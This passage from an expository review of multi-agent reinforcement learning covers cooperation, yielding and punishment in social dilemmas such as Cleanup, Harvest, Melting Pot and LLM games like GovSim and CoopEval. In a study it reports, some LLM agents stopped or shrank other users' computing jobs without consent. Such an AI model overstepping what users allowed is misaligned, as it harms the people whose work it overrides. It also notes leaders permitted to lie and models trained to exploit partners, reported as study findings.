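Cooperating has the higher value in both rows, so the agent cooperates even with a rival that always defects. In effect, it maximises an estimate of the joint reward, which makes it similar to agents with preferences about others' rewards. A self-interested PPO agent exploited it, averaging 3.7 per round while the cooperator got 0.7.

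Morri and colleagues therefore added a second mode that subtracts the rival's value instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how much it has lost because its rival acted less cooperatively than expected. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to this hostile mode for a fixed number of steps, then returns to cooperating.

With switching, the agent and its PPO opponent together averaged 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when both were learning from scratch, compared with only 2 for two PPO agents. The agent didn't need to see its opponent's rewards, but it assumed that the opponent's position mirrored its own. The method still worked when the two players' payoffs differed in size, as long as both had the same kinds of choice and the same basic dilemma. But a fed agent facing a hungry one might misjudge how hard its rival would fight.

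Punishment was less useful in a small two-player version of Cleanup, the river-cleaning game. The switching agent fired its beam far more often than agents trained with copies of themselves, and its PPO partner cleaned somewhat more. But total reward averaged 16, compared with 18 when the agent always stayed in its cooperative mode and 14 for two PPO agents. These differences are small compared with the variation between the five runs. Still, punishing a rival also reduces the apples available to the punisher, because the rival can't clean while it is out of play.

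### Meeting the same rival again

All these forms of reciprocity depend on an agent's behaviour affecting how others treat it later. This effect weakens when agents have many possible partners. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 deep Q-learners on networks and had each play the Prisoner's Dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours. An agent could see its opponent's previous action but not who the opponent was.

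Agents with more neighbours defected more. In randomly linked networks, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link between any two agents exceeded 20%. Defection was also more common when the average path between agents was short, even with the same number of links. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster through networks with shorter paths.

One paper likens having many neighbours to having a lower discount factor (γ), because an agent that cooperates today may next meet an opponent with a completely different policy and so can't count on getting anything back. With the paper's payoffs, an agent facing tit for tat should cooperate if γ is above 0.2, yet agents in dense networks still learned to defect with γ set at 0.99.

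Geng and colleagues derived a similar condition for populations in which agents have good or bad reputations. Cooperating with partners in good standing is stable if γq > c/b, where q is the chance that an agent can see its partner's reputation. If b is five times c and q is 0.2 or lower, no discount factor is high enough to make this cooperation stable.

Larger groups also make cooperation harder to sustain. In a group version of the two-state game, each member's contribution is multiplied by 2.8 in the productive state and 1.2 in the degraded one, and the group divides the result equally. The chance of degradation equals the proportion of defectors, so a single defector is less likely to cause it in a larger group. Cooperation is stable in groups of up to four when γ is close to 1, and in groups of up to three when γ is 0.7.

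In experiments by Son and colleagues, letting agents choose their partners helped them cooperate, but revealing the partners' identities could undo the benefit. Mutual cooperation spread quickly when agents saw only each opponent's last action, but fell to less than 30% of interactions when they could also see the opponent's identity. A defector then only had to learn to exploit the one partner it chose, while a popular cooperator had to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. Showing agents five or ten past actions largely removed the problem.

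Knowing which rival they faced also led agents to defect in the experiment with varied opponents, and led to one-sided yielding in the dominance experiments of Rachum and colleagues. In all three cases, agents could learn a separate response to each rival instead of a general rule for treating others.

### Crowding around food

Agents can also yield by moving somewhere else. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) simulates 448 producers and 192 free riders on a ring of 64 patches. Producers create a resource that both types consume, and every agent loses reward when its patch is crowded. Agents cannot change type and learn only whether to stay or move one patch left or right, so the experiment tests how they share space, not whether they learn to produce.

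The producers learned to head for richer patches, which their own output made richer still, so they ended up in dense clusters. When they learned much faster than the free riders, the clusters sometimes travelled around the ring in bands. After 200 episodes of training, the group was worse off than if everyone had moved at random. When only the producers learned, total reward was 1,759, compared with 2,199 for random movement. Clustering raised the benefit from the resource by about 70 but increased the losses from crowding by about 500.

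These agents gave future rewards some weight, but an agent that joins a crowded patch bears only its own share of the crowding. Zhang and Zhao then penalized each agent during training for the losses its presence imposed on others in the same patch. When both types learned at the same rate, this raised the total, measured without the penalty, from 1,977 to 2,203, and the clusters disappeared. When only the producers learned, the penalty recovered about 63% of the loss.

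## Do agents yield more when other agents' rewards count in their own?

Zhang and Zhao's crowding penalty made an agent's reward depend partly on the losses it imposed on others. Designers can go further and include other agents' rewards in the reward an agent learns from. That agent then has a reason to leave food for a rival even if the rival never does anything in return.

### Penalties for having less and for having more

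Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model from economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. Each agent learns from its own reward minus two penalties, one for having less than others and one for having more:

learning reward = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is what agent i has just earned in the game, and N is the number of agents. The weight α applies to having less and β to having more. The e terms are smoothed rewards, running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

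eᵢ now = γλ × eᵢ one step earlier + rᵢ

The discount factor γ and a second number, λ, together set how quickly past rewards fade. Without smoothing, two agents that ate equally often but at different moments would look unequal whenever either of them ate.

Hughes and colleagues use "envy" and "guilt" as informal names for the two penalty terms in the formula. They got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. The table applies these weights to three agents on a step when nobody eats.

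| Agent | Smoothed reward | Penalty for having less | Penalty for having more | Learning reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 0 | 0.225 | −0.225 |
| Blue | 3 | 7.5 | 0.075 | −7.575 |
| Green | 0 | 22.5 | 0 | −22.5 |

Red's small penalty recurs at every step until its lead fades. Eating another apple raises the penalty by 0.05. If smoothed rewards fade by 2.5% per step, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and Red stays ahead, the added penalties total about 1.4. That is more than the apple is worth, so Red should leave it.

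Green can narrow the gap by eating more or by lowering the others' rewards. In these games, an agent can fire a beam that reduces another agent's reward by 50 and the firing agent's by 1. Ignoring fading, hitting Red would improve Green's learning reward on that step from −22.5 to about −12.1, although Green would gain no food.

### Guilt in one game, fines in the other

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games. Harvest is a version of the commons game with fines instead of removals. In Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, agents get no direct reward for cleaning. Ordinary self-interested agents did badly in both games.

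Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups where every agent was guilty, two agents consistently cleaned a lot, and the group collected many more apples. Cleaning was the quickest way for an agent to reduce its lead, because it produced apples for the others. Envy didn't help, since fining an agent for eating doesn't make cleaning more rewarding.

In Harvest, guilt improved results only slightly, while envy improved them much more. One envious agent among five was enough, because it fined agents that overharvested. The other four had ordinary selfish rewards and left apples on the trees only to avoid fines.

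This enforcement was very wasteful. Each fine destroyed 51 units of reward, the amount agents get from eating 51 apples, so the group's total reward was far lower than the number of apples it ate.

The penalties also helped agents learn, but this benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed them. An agent that strips a patch loses future apples only much later, while an inequity penalty or a fine arrives almost at once. Some of the improvement may therefore come from agents learning sooner that stripping a patch reduces their own future rewards.

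### When agents have unequal opportunities

Comparing raw rewards can backfire if some agents earn more for the same behaviour. Demir and colleagues trained ten deep Q-learners in Harvest, with five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. Under the inequity penalties, the low-reward agents eventually stopped moving, and the others collected all the remaining apples. The low-reward agents had probably failed to learn a better policy rather than learned to yield, because eating apples would have narrowed the reward gap.

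The researchers also tested social value orientation, which penalises an agent when the ratio between others' rewards and its own differs from a target. Both types of agent fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. The low-reward agents were apparently singling them out, because removing an agent with higher rewards reduces inequality.

Demir and colleagues therefore measured each agent's smoothed reward against its own range:

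score = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

Suppose a low-reward agent is at 4 in a range from 0 to 5, and a high-reward agent is at 12 in a range from 0 to 15. The raw gap is 8, but each agent scores 0.8 when scaled to its own range, so neither incurs a penalty. The researchers also varied the strength of the social penalties by agent type, and when agents met, they could exchange estimates of how others were doing.

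With these changes, the low-reward agents in Harvest stopped singling out the others. In Coins, two agents with unequal rewards learned to take only coins of their own colour, while ordinary learners took coins of either colour. The changes also helped in a version of Harvest where half the agents had a wider beam. There, the original inequity penalties had raised rewards but widened the gap between the two types of agent.

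However, an agent that has never eaten much has a low maximum, so it can score close to 1 while still eating very little.

### Valuing both the total and its division

Inequity penalties don't reward an agent for making others better off, and it can satisfy them by making everyone equally poor. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper posted online in July 2026, combined concern for others' rewards with concern for equality. For two agents, the formula is:

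value = (w × ownᵖ + (1 − w) × otherᵖ)^(1/p)

"Own" and "other" are the two agents' future returns, and w is the weight on the agent's own. When p is 1, the agent adds the weighted returns, and lower values of p favour equality. With w and p both at 0.5, two returns of 8 have a value of 8, while returns of 16 and 0 have a value of 4.

The researchers tested this in a two-agent version of Cleanup where half of all attempts to clean failed. They trained each type of agent ten times. On their measure of equality, 0 means one agent gets everything.

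| What the agents learned from | Runs in which both cleaned | Total reward per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Inequity penalties | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

Agents that learned from the average reward divided the work completely, with one cleaning and the other eating almost all the apples. An apple adds just as much to the cleaner's reward when its partner eats it, so the cleaner has no reason to eat apples itself and yields them without the two agents sharing.

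Under the combined preference, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs when cleaning always worked. In Harvest, agents with this preference earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for agents with inequity penalties. The Harvest result is weaker evidence because every method used the same single random start.

### Estimating what others earn

These methods usually give agents direct access to one another's rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) replaces those rewards with estimates. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies the same predictor to other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. It still needs access to those observations and actions during training.

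The table gives average rewards from eight runs in October's paper, with five agents in Cleanup and seven in Commons Harvest. "Benevolent" agents learn to favour actions that benefit others.

| Type of agent | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: poorest agent | Harvest: total | Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
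| Benevolent, estimated rewards | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity penalties, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity penalties, estimated rewards | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

In the most productive groups, the poorest agent got almost nothing. In the Cleanup group that collected 1,530 apples, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. The group with inequity penalties and estimated rewards collected about 12% fewer apples, but its agents divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

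The agents with estimated rewards and inequity penalties also took account of what others were about to earn, so their results don't show that estimates are better than true rewards. Without this look-ahead to others' earnings, an agent that has just cleaned the river seems to be falling behind, even though apples will soon grow for it. When agents could see only part of the map, the look-ahead became misleading and their cooperation collapsed.

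In Harvest, a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward raised the total reward to 302 and the poorest agent's reward to 31. No group of agents with a social preference achieved a higher reward for its poorest member. Some of the improvement in this game may therefore come from a change in the size of the learning signal.

Mohamed and colleagues also used a game called Escape Room, where some agents must pull a lever and lose 1 point so that others can earn 10. Without a record of past rewards, the same agents pulled the lever in every episode in successful groups. Adding such a record spread the losses among the agents, but the group earned only about a quarter of the best possible total.

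### Did the designers build the yielding in?

An agent that lets its rival eat is unsurprising if its own reward rises when the rival eats. This objection is strongest for a simple test by Hughes and colleagues, in which one agent had all the apples and could press a button to send the uneaten ones to another. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones, although they could only lose apples by doing so. The agents had to learn what the button did, but the designers had already given the guilty ones a reason to press it through their reward.

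The usual reply is that designers supply a preference, and agents must still learn when and how to act on it. The inequity formula has no terms for rivers, patches or fines. Agents with the same formula took on different roles in Cleanup, and the penalty that led them to clean had little effect in Harvest. Some preferences produced behaviour their designers didn't want, such as attacks on richer agents.

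This reply is convincing about the methods agents use, such as cleaning or dividing the work, but it doesn't show that agents learned their willingness to give something up. The four selfish agents in Harvest are a partial exception, because their rewards never included anyone else's. They learned restraint in response to fines, and only the enforcer had a built-in preference.

How much weight agents give to others' rewards also matters. Willis and colleagues started with selfish policies and gradually made agents share more of their rewards. In one seven-agent game, average total reward rose from 295 to 540 when the share that agents kept fell from 33% to 29%. At 29%, an agent's own reward still counts about 2.5 times as much as each other agent's, so these agents needed to give others' rewards some weight, but far less than their own. An agent with this weighting should give up one unit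 of reward only if the others gain more than 2.5 units in total.

### Can selection produce the preference?

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used evolution to set how other agents' rewards counted in each agent's own. They trained a population of 50 agents in groups of five. A small neural network converted the rewards of everyone in the group into an extra reward for each agent, and selection gradually changed the network's weights.

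In one experiment, each agent had its own reward network, and selection favoured agents that earned more themselves. When groups were chosen at random, the networks became largely selfish. Agents with these networks did no better in Cleanup than agents without them, which earned nothing, and only moderately better in Harvest. Brown's objection to explaining territories by their benefit to the population applies here too, because an agent that helps everyone gains no advantage over its competitors.

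Grouping cooperative agents together helped agents do much better, but only if they also had reward networks.

The researchers then gave all five players in a group the same reward network. They selected networks by the group's total reward, but still selected each agent's policy by its own reward. Even with random grouping, these agents did as well as agents with the hand-designed inequity penalties. In Cleanup, the evolved network was fairly simple and made other agents' rewards rewarding in themselves. Harvest seemed to require a more complicated network.

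Wang and colleagues therefore showed that designers don't have to write the preference into the reward by hand. But the selection rules they chose still favored it, because they selected on the group's reward and gave every player in a group the same motives, so no player could be more selfish than the rest of its group.

### Letting agents send rewards

Agents can also influence one another's rewards while remaining selfish. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten deep Q-learners in Harvest a second beam that sent a reward of 1, divided among any agents within range. The beam that removes rivals stayed in the game. The researchers tested three rules for gifts:

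- **Zero-sum.** The giver loses 1 whenever its gift reaches someone.
- **Fixed budget.** Each agent can give away 40 per episode without losing any reward itself.
- **Replenishable budget.** Each agent can give away 1 for every two apples it collects, again without a loss.

The harvest collapsed under both budget rules, just as it did for agents without gifts. It dipped only briefly under the zero-sum rule, and those agents reached their best performance about 2,000 episodes earlier than the others. But gifting then fell almost to zero under every rule.

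Much of the benefit seems to have come from better aim with the removal beam. Agents choose many random actions early in training, so under the zero-sum rule they kept giving rewards away by accident. They could avoid these losses by removing any agent in front of them. They became accurate with the beam before food ran short, and later needed far fewer shots to keep the number of harvesters down.

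Gifts may also have encouraged some restraint. When the researchers turned off both beams, agents trained under the zero-sum rule were slower to become greedy than the others, although they eventually used up the map's resources too. Testing a beam that penalised its user without rewarding anyone would help show how much the gifts contributed.

Gifting probably faded because the agents couldn't tell one another apart. A selfish agent gains from giving only if the recipient then behaves differently, and these agents couldn't direct gifts towards those that gave something back. Lupu and Precup suggest that generosity would last only if agents could identify cheaters.

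### Selfish agents in a mixed group

Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because they kept Cleanup going only when they made up a large part of the group. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that in a group of five, with β set to 2, a free rider earns 3 in the short run and a cleaner earns 1. A guilty free rider is 2 ahead of every cleaner, so each cleaner lowers the free rider's learning reward by 2 × 2/4 = 1.

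| Cleaners among the other four | Guilty agent that free-rides | Guilty agent that cleans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 |

A guilty agent benefits from cleaning only if at least three others also clean. If the group has one selfish member, the four guilty agents can keep cleaning, because each has three other cleaners. With two selfish members, each guilty agent has only two other cleaners and no longer benefits from cleaning. The selfish agents have no penalty for being ahead, so guilt gives them no reason to clean.

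An envious agent is harder to exploit because its fines also work on selfish agents. Agents with Wei and colleagues' combined preference tend not to punish free riders, which could leave them open to exploitation in a mixed group. Morri and colleagues' reciprocal agent had the same weakness until they added a hostile mode.

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), variety within a group helped purely selfish learners overcome mutual defection in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because some learned faster than others. But those agents were all selfish and differed only in how they learned. In a group that mixes guilty and selfish agents, the selfish ones can keep eating while the guilty ones clean, until too few cleaners remain to make guilt effective.

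## Does learned sharing hold with unfamiliar partners and in language-model agents?

In the Trading Game, many agents exchanged food every night with one partner but exchanged little or nothing with another that carried the same food. Agents that train together adapt to one another's habits, and sharing that depends on those habits may stop when the partners change. Researchers can test this by placing trained agents among others they did not train with. They need a different test for language models, which already have habits from human text and general training when they start a game.

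### Training a group and changing its company

Melting Pot, the collection that includes Commons Harvest and Territory, was designed for tests with strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* sets out the method:

1. Researchers train a group of agents in a game, using any method they like.
2. The designers of the test separately train other agents, called bots, to behave in a particular way. For example, they may reward a bot for hitting other players.
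3. The designers put members of the group and bots into the same game. Learning has stopped, so the agents must manage with the policies they already have.
4. The score is the average reward of the group's members. The bots' rewards don't count.

Trained agents can be tested as a majority joined by a few visitors, or as the visitors. Another test fills every place with copies of a single agent. Seven agents trained in Cleanup with the V-MPO algorithm to maximise the group's average reward earned 189 each, but copies of one agent playing together earned only 14 each. The original group had probably divided the work between cleaners and eaters, and a group of only cleaners or only eaters collects few apples.

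Agapiou and colleagues later expanded the collection to more than 50 games and 250 tests.

### Restraint and defence among strangers

The table shows the average reward of V-MPO agents in two versions of Commons Harvest, each with 16 players. The strangers fire their beams often in both versions and also overharvest in the open version.

| Map and training | No strangers | 2 strangers | 6 strangers | 12 strangers |
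|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, shared reward | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 | Not tested |
| Open, self-interested | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 | Not tested |
| Closed rooms, shared reward | 26.1 | 26.0 | 16.3 | 4.7 |
| Closed rooms, self-interested | 99.4 | 96.8 | 91.4 | 81.2 |

On the open map, agents with a shared reward did well among themselves because they left apples to regrow. With two strangers present, their reward fell by almost two thirds, and with six, they earned less than self-interested agents. The strangers both ate apples and knocked agents out of play, so the scores don't show which reduced the reward more. Agents that moved at random also lost about two thirds of their reward with two strangers present.

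Self-interested agents in closed rooms kept 82% of their reward even when three quarters of the players were strangers. An agent guarding the only entrance can treat every visitor alike, but one that leaves apples on a tree depends on others to leave them too.

Agents that have learned to divide land peacefully can fail to defend it against strangers. In the Rooms version of Territory, one group of self-interested agents averaged 236 each, but a member of that group earned only 27 when placed among eight aggressive strangers. A better result was possible, since an agent trained directly against those strangers averaged 273. The peaceful agents had divided the map without much fighting, so they had little reason to learn how to hold a room under attack.

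### Scoring well by exploiting strangers who yield

Self-interested agents earned nothing in Cleanup when they played only with each other. When three of them joined four unfamiliar bots that cleaned and rarely ate, their average reward was between 92 and 331, depending on the algorithm. Their reward fell back to zero when the unfamiliar bots only ate, so their high scores with the cleaning bots came entirely from those bots' work.

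Melting Pot's version of Chicken includes a similar test, in which one trained agent joins seven bots that nearly always play dove. Self-interested agents averaged 70 to 77, and agents trained on a shared reward averaged 21 to 34. When agents played only with others trained the same way, those with a shared reward did better. Melting Pot describes hawk as the correct policy for the agent joining the bots, so a high score is evidence that the agent exploited them.

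The designers also measured the bots' rewards, which were higher on average alongside agents trained on a shared reward. A score that left out the bots' rewards would not include this benefit.

Other tests reward agents for giving way. In a version of Köster and colleagues' berry-planting game, four agents that earn more from red berries join twelve bots that plant green ones. The visitors do best to accept green, because replanting the field would slow everyone's harvest. Self-interested agents scored 126 to 140, compared with 161 for an agent trained directly on the test. But an agent can eat green berries without planting any, so we can't tell from the score alone whether it adopted the bots' convention.

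### What the 2023 contest rewarded

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition that used four of these games, including Cleanup and Territory: Rooms. Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation, where their agents faced 51 tests the teams had not seen. Eight teams beat the best previously published method.

The winning entry was a set of hand-written programs, one for each game. They could tell teammates from strangers and used ordinary path-finding to reach their goals. The developers adjusted them by hand after watching them perform. Many teams with high scores left the bots with low rewards, and this was worst among the hand-written entries. In one recorded game of Territory, two agents from the same entry removed the only stranger and then shared the land only with each other.

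*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the leading entries were good at cooperating. The study used labels for what each test demanded, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Its statistical model gives an entry a probability of success for each of seven demands. This probability is the entry's ability to meet the demand, θ, if the test makes that demand, and otherwise a base rate, ρ, that reflects the entry's general competence. The expected score is the product of the seven probabilities.

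The table applies this to two invented entries, with half the tests demanding reciprocity and half demanding nothing.

| Entry | Score with no demand | Score when reciprocity is needed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ρ = 0.95, θ = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| B: ρ = 0.90, θ = 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Entry A wins although B is better at reciprocity. Similarly, in the real contest, high-scoring entries had higher base rates, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The evidence is limited because some demands appeared in only a few tests, and for several entries the labels predicted scores poorly.

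The organisers' next contest used agents built on language models in a text-based environment called Concordia. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that some agents did well in particular situations, but few did well across settings and partners. Agents fell short partly because they lost track of their goals, were vulnerable to selfish partners and relied on a model that behaved inconsistently.

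### What a prompted model brings to the game

In most experiments with language models, researchers describe the game in words and ask the model for its next action. The model can adapt by reading a record of earlier rounds, but playing doesn't change its parameters. If it leaves fish for others in a fishing game, it may be following its instructions, imitating human writing about fairness, or working out that restraint is in its interest. It hasn't learned restraint from the game's rewards the way Perolat and colleagues' agents learned to attack.

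Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a well-known environment for such experiments, in 2024. Its agents draw on a common resource, such as fish in a lake, and discuss how to manage it. Larger commercial models sustained the resource more often than other models did.

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added leaders and elections to GovSim. Each cycle of their simulation has five phases:

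1. Candidates for leader propose policies for managing the resource.
2. The other agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes wins.
3. Every agent privately chooses how much to harvest. What remains is then multiplied by a random number between 1 and 3, up to a maximum.
4. The leader, who alone sees what each agent took, issues a report, and the group discusses it. The leader may lie.
5. The agents reflect on what to do next and carry their memories into the following cycle.

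If the stock falls below a minimum, such as 5 units, the simulation ends. The sustainable harvest per agent is the most that everyone can take while the stock still returns to its maximum, or as near to it as possible:

threshold = max((S × ρ − M) / (k × ρ), 0)

S is the current stock, M the maximum, k the number of agents and ρ the growth factor (unrelated to the base rate above). With a full stock of 100, eight agents and a growth factor of 2, the threshold is 100/16, or 6.25 units each. The agents then take 50 in total, and the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If each takes 10 instead, the remaining 20 grow back only to 40. The threshold is then zero, because even an untouched stock would grow only to 80. The agents could still take 2.5 each and keep the stock at 40 indefinitely, but it would never return to 100.

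Because growth is random, 6.25 is safe only on average. With a growth factor of 1.2, the threshold at a full stock is about 2.

### Do elected leaders make agents take less?

Across three language models, groups with elected leaders harvested 55% more in total than groups without leaders, and their resource lasted more than twice as long. The table gives results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest. A "prosocial" leader is told to value the group's reward, and a "competitive" leader is told to get ahead of the others.

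| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Runs that lasted to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |

In these runs, a permanent prosocial leader did better than the average elected one and also produced a more equal division. Elections helped by letting voters avoid a bad leader. Voters generally preferred candidates who cared about the group, and competitive candidates often received no votes. However, among groups of 20 agents using GPT-4.1, one set of groups with elected leaders harvested 207, compared with 173 for those with a fixed prosocial leader.

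The comparison with leaderless groups doesn't isolate the effect of voting. All the agents in those groups were neutral, while half of each eight-agent group with elections were candidates whose personalities the researchers chose. In one set of groups, altruistic and prosocial candidates took about 4.7 units per cycle, and competitive ones took 11.5. Some agents therefore took less because their instructions told them to care about others. A group with the same eight personalities but no election would be a better comparison.

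### Changing the rules instead of the agents

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models cooperate when the rules make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. The study paired six models with one another in four social dilemmas. In the ordinary one-shot versions, every model consistently defected, with or without extended reasoning.

In one of the games, a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got nothing. The researchers changed the rules of each game in four ways.

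Under repetition, the same players meet again with a fixed probability, which works like a discount factor. Cooperating with a partner who plays grim trigger is worthwhile here when that probability is above 1/2. Under reputation, players change partners but can see how a new partner has behaved before.

Under mediation, players can let a third party choose for them. If the mediator cooperates when both players delegate and defects when only one does, delegating is never worse than playing alone. A player whose partner delegates gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing alone. If the partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects on the player's behalf, which is the best reply.

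In a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2, each player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation between capable models. Cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when the models faced varied partners. The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. This selection increased cooperation under these rules.

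The models usually justified their choices at least partly by self-interest, so their cooperation depended on somebody enforcing the rules rather than on a generous disposition. Contracts and mediators, like the automatic swap in Fruit Market, prevent a partner from taking a concession and giving nothing back.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

In practice, the people sharing a resource may each have their own agent, with no contract between them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of such agents with a single coordinator agent that served every user. The study used five recent models and 77 scenarios in which users shared a computing budget, a software release queue, a clinic's calendar or a group order. The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings.

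In the computing scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers needed more than their joint budget allowed. Teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result when the agents could exchange messages and 7% when they couldn't, compared with 64% for the coordinator. With a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16.

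An idle agent leaves the budget to others, but this helps the group only if someone uses it for the most valuable work. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Within the same scenario, episodes with such interference usually achieved more than those without it. Leaving other users' jobs alone was considerate but could keep low-value work running.

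Agents in the clinic also gave way too readily. The calendar was full, so booking an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment. When Opus 5 teams missed an urgent patient's deadline, they had often booked that patient for a later day instead of moving someone else. Instructing the teams to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised their success rate from 71% to 95%. The coordinator achieved 84% without those instructions.

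A generous offer could also fail because an agent read it too late. In the group bookings, one user might offer to pay more than an equal share so that others could pay less. Teams honoured these offers about half as often as the coordinator did. The message was nearly always delivered to the agent making the booking, but in a third to a half of episodes that agent had committed before reading it. The researchers reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the offer in 73% of them, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule.

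The coordinator had all the information and served every user, so its advantage doesn't measure how selfish the separate agents were. Showing each agent every user's request, while still having it serve only one user, would help separate the effects of conflicting interests from those of missing information.

Agents can also waste a shared resource because they are too similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave nine agents a choice of services with limited capacity, where at most eight requests could succeed. In two models, groups whose members each received a different random number wasted markedly less capacity than groups whose members all received the same one, although the overall rate of choosing each service barely changed. This fits Maynard Smith and Parker's point that an arbitrary difference can settle who gives way,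 since identical agents with identical information have no such difference to use.

### Training language models inside the game

To test whether a language model learns to concede, researchers must update its parameters using rewards from the game, then compare its behaviour before and after. Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 experiments in this area that fine-tuned language models.

Tennant and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They added moral rewards, based either on the players' combined payoff or on a rule against defecting against a cooperator. The model could unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of what it learned carried over to other simple games. But the researchers had built an incentive to cooperate into the reward, as Hughes and colleagues did with their inequity penalties.

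Piche and colleagues came closer to testing independent learners. Their models tended to cooperate at first, but ordinary reinforcement learning on the games' own rewards made them opportunistic, and they learned to exploit even advanced commercial models. Models trained with a version of Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method of Duque and colleagues, instead learned to cooperate in a way that greedy partners found hard to exploit.

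A prompted model's generosity may therefore disappear once it trains on its own rewards. These experiments used social dilemmas without territory to guard or rivals to chase away, so they don't test whether a language model would learn to give up food when defending it was no longer worthwhile.

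## How can cooperation be told from behaviour that only looks like it?

An agent that stops eating while food remains may be giving it up for others, or it may just have somewhere better to go. Watching it for longer may not settle the question. Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues, in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, point out that behaviour can be simpler or more complex than the process that produces it. A more reliable method is to change the agent's situation and see whether it still leaves the food.

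### Eight explanations for half a patch

Suppose Red finds a patch of ten apples, eats five and walks away, and Blue eats the other five. The table lists eight possible explanations, each with a test and the result to expect if that explanation is correct.

| Explanation | Test | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Red had no use for the apples | Cut the supply to five | Red eats all five |
| Driving Blue away takes too long | Make each removal last longer | Red starts to attack |
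| Red aims badly | Widen Red's beam | Red's attacks succeed, and it leaves fewer apples |
| Red hasn't discovered fighting | Retrain Red against a fixed Blue, starting with examples of successful attacks | Red keeps attacking and earns more |
| Blue would hit back | Take away Blue's beam | Red stops leaving apples |
| Blue gives something in return | Block the return | Red stops leaving apples |
| Red's reward counts Blue's apples | Replace Blue with a stranger that gives nothing back | Red still leaves apples |
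| This run settled on a poor habit | Repeat the training many times, and retrain Red against a fixed Blue | Other runs differ, and the retrained Red earns more |

The easiest explanation to check is surplus, meaning that the agent left a resource it did not need. Malenfant and Richards give the example of a neighbour who leaves a parking space open. You benefit, but the neighbour may not have needed the space.

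Measuring how long an agent takes to hit its rival helps to separate the next three explanations. When two agents split limited food evenly, an attack is worthwhile only if it keeps the rival away for longer than it takes to aim. Suppose a hit removes Blue for 15 steps, and researchers write a program that aims as well as the game allows. If this program needs 20 steps to hit Blue, Red gets more food by letting Blue eat, and this is tolerated theft. If the program needs 8 steps and Red needs 20, Red aims too slowly for an attack to be worthwhile, as may have been true of the small networks in Gathering. If Red also needs only 8 steps when researchers make it attack, but never attacks otherwise, it probably hasn't learned that attacking would get it more food.

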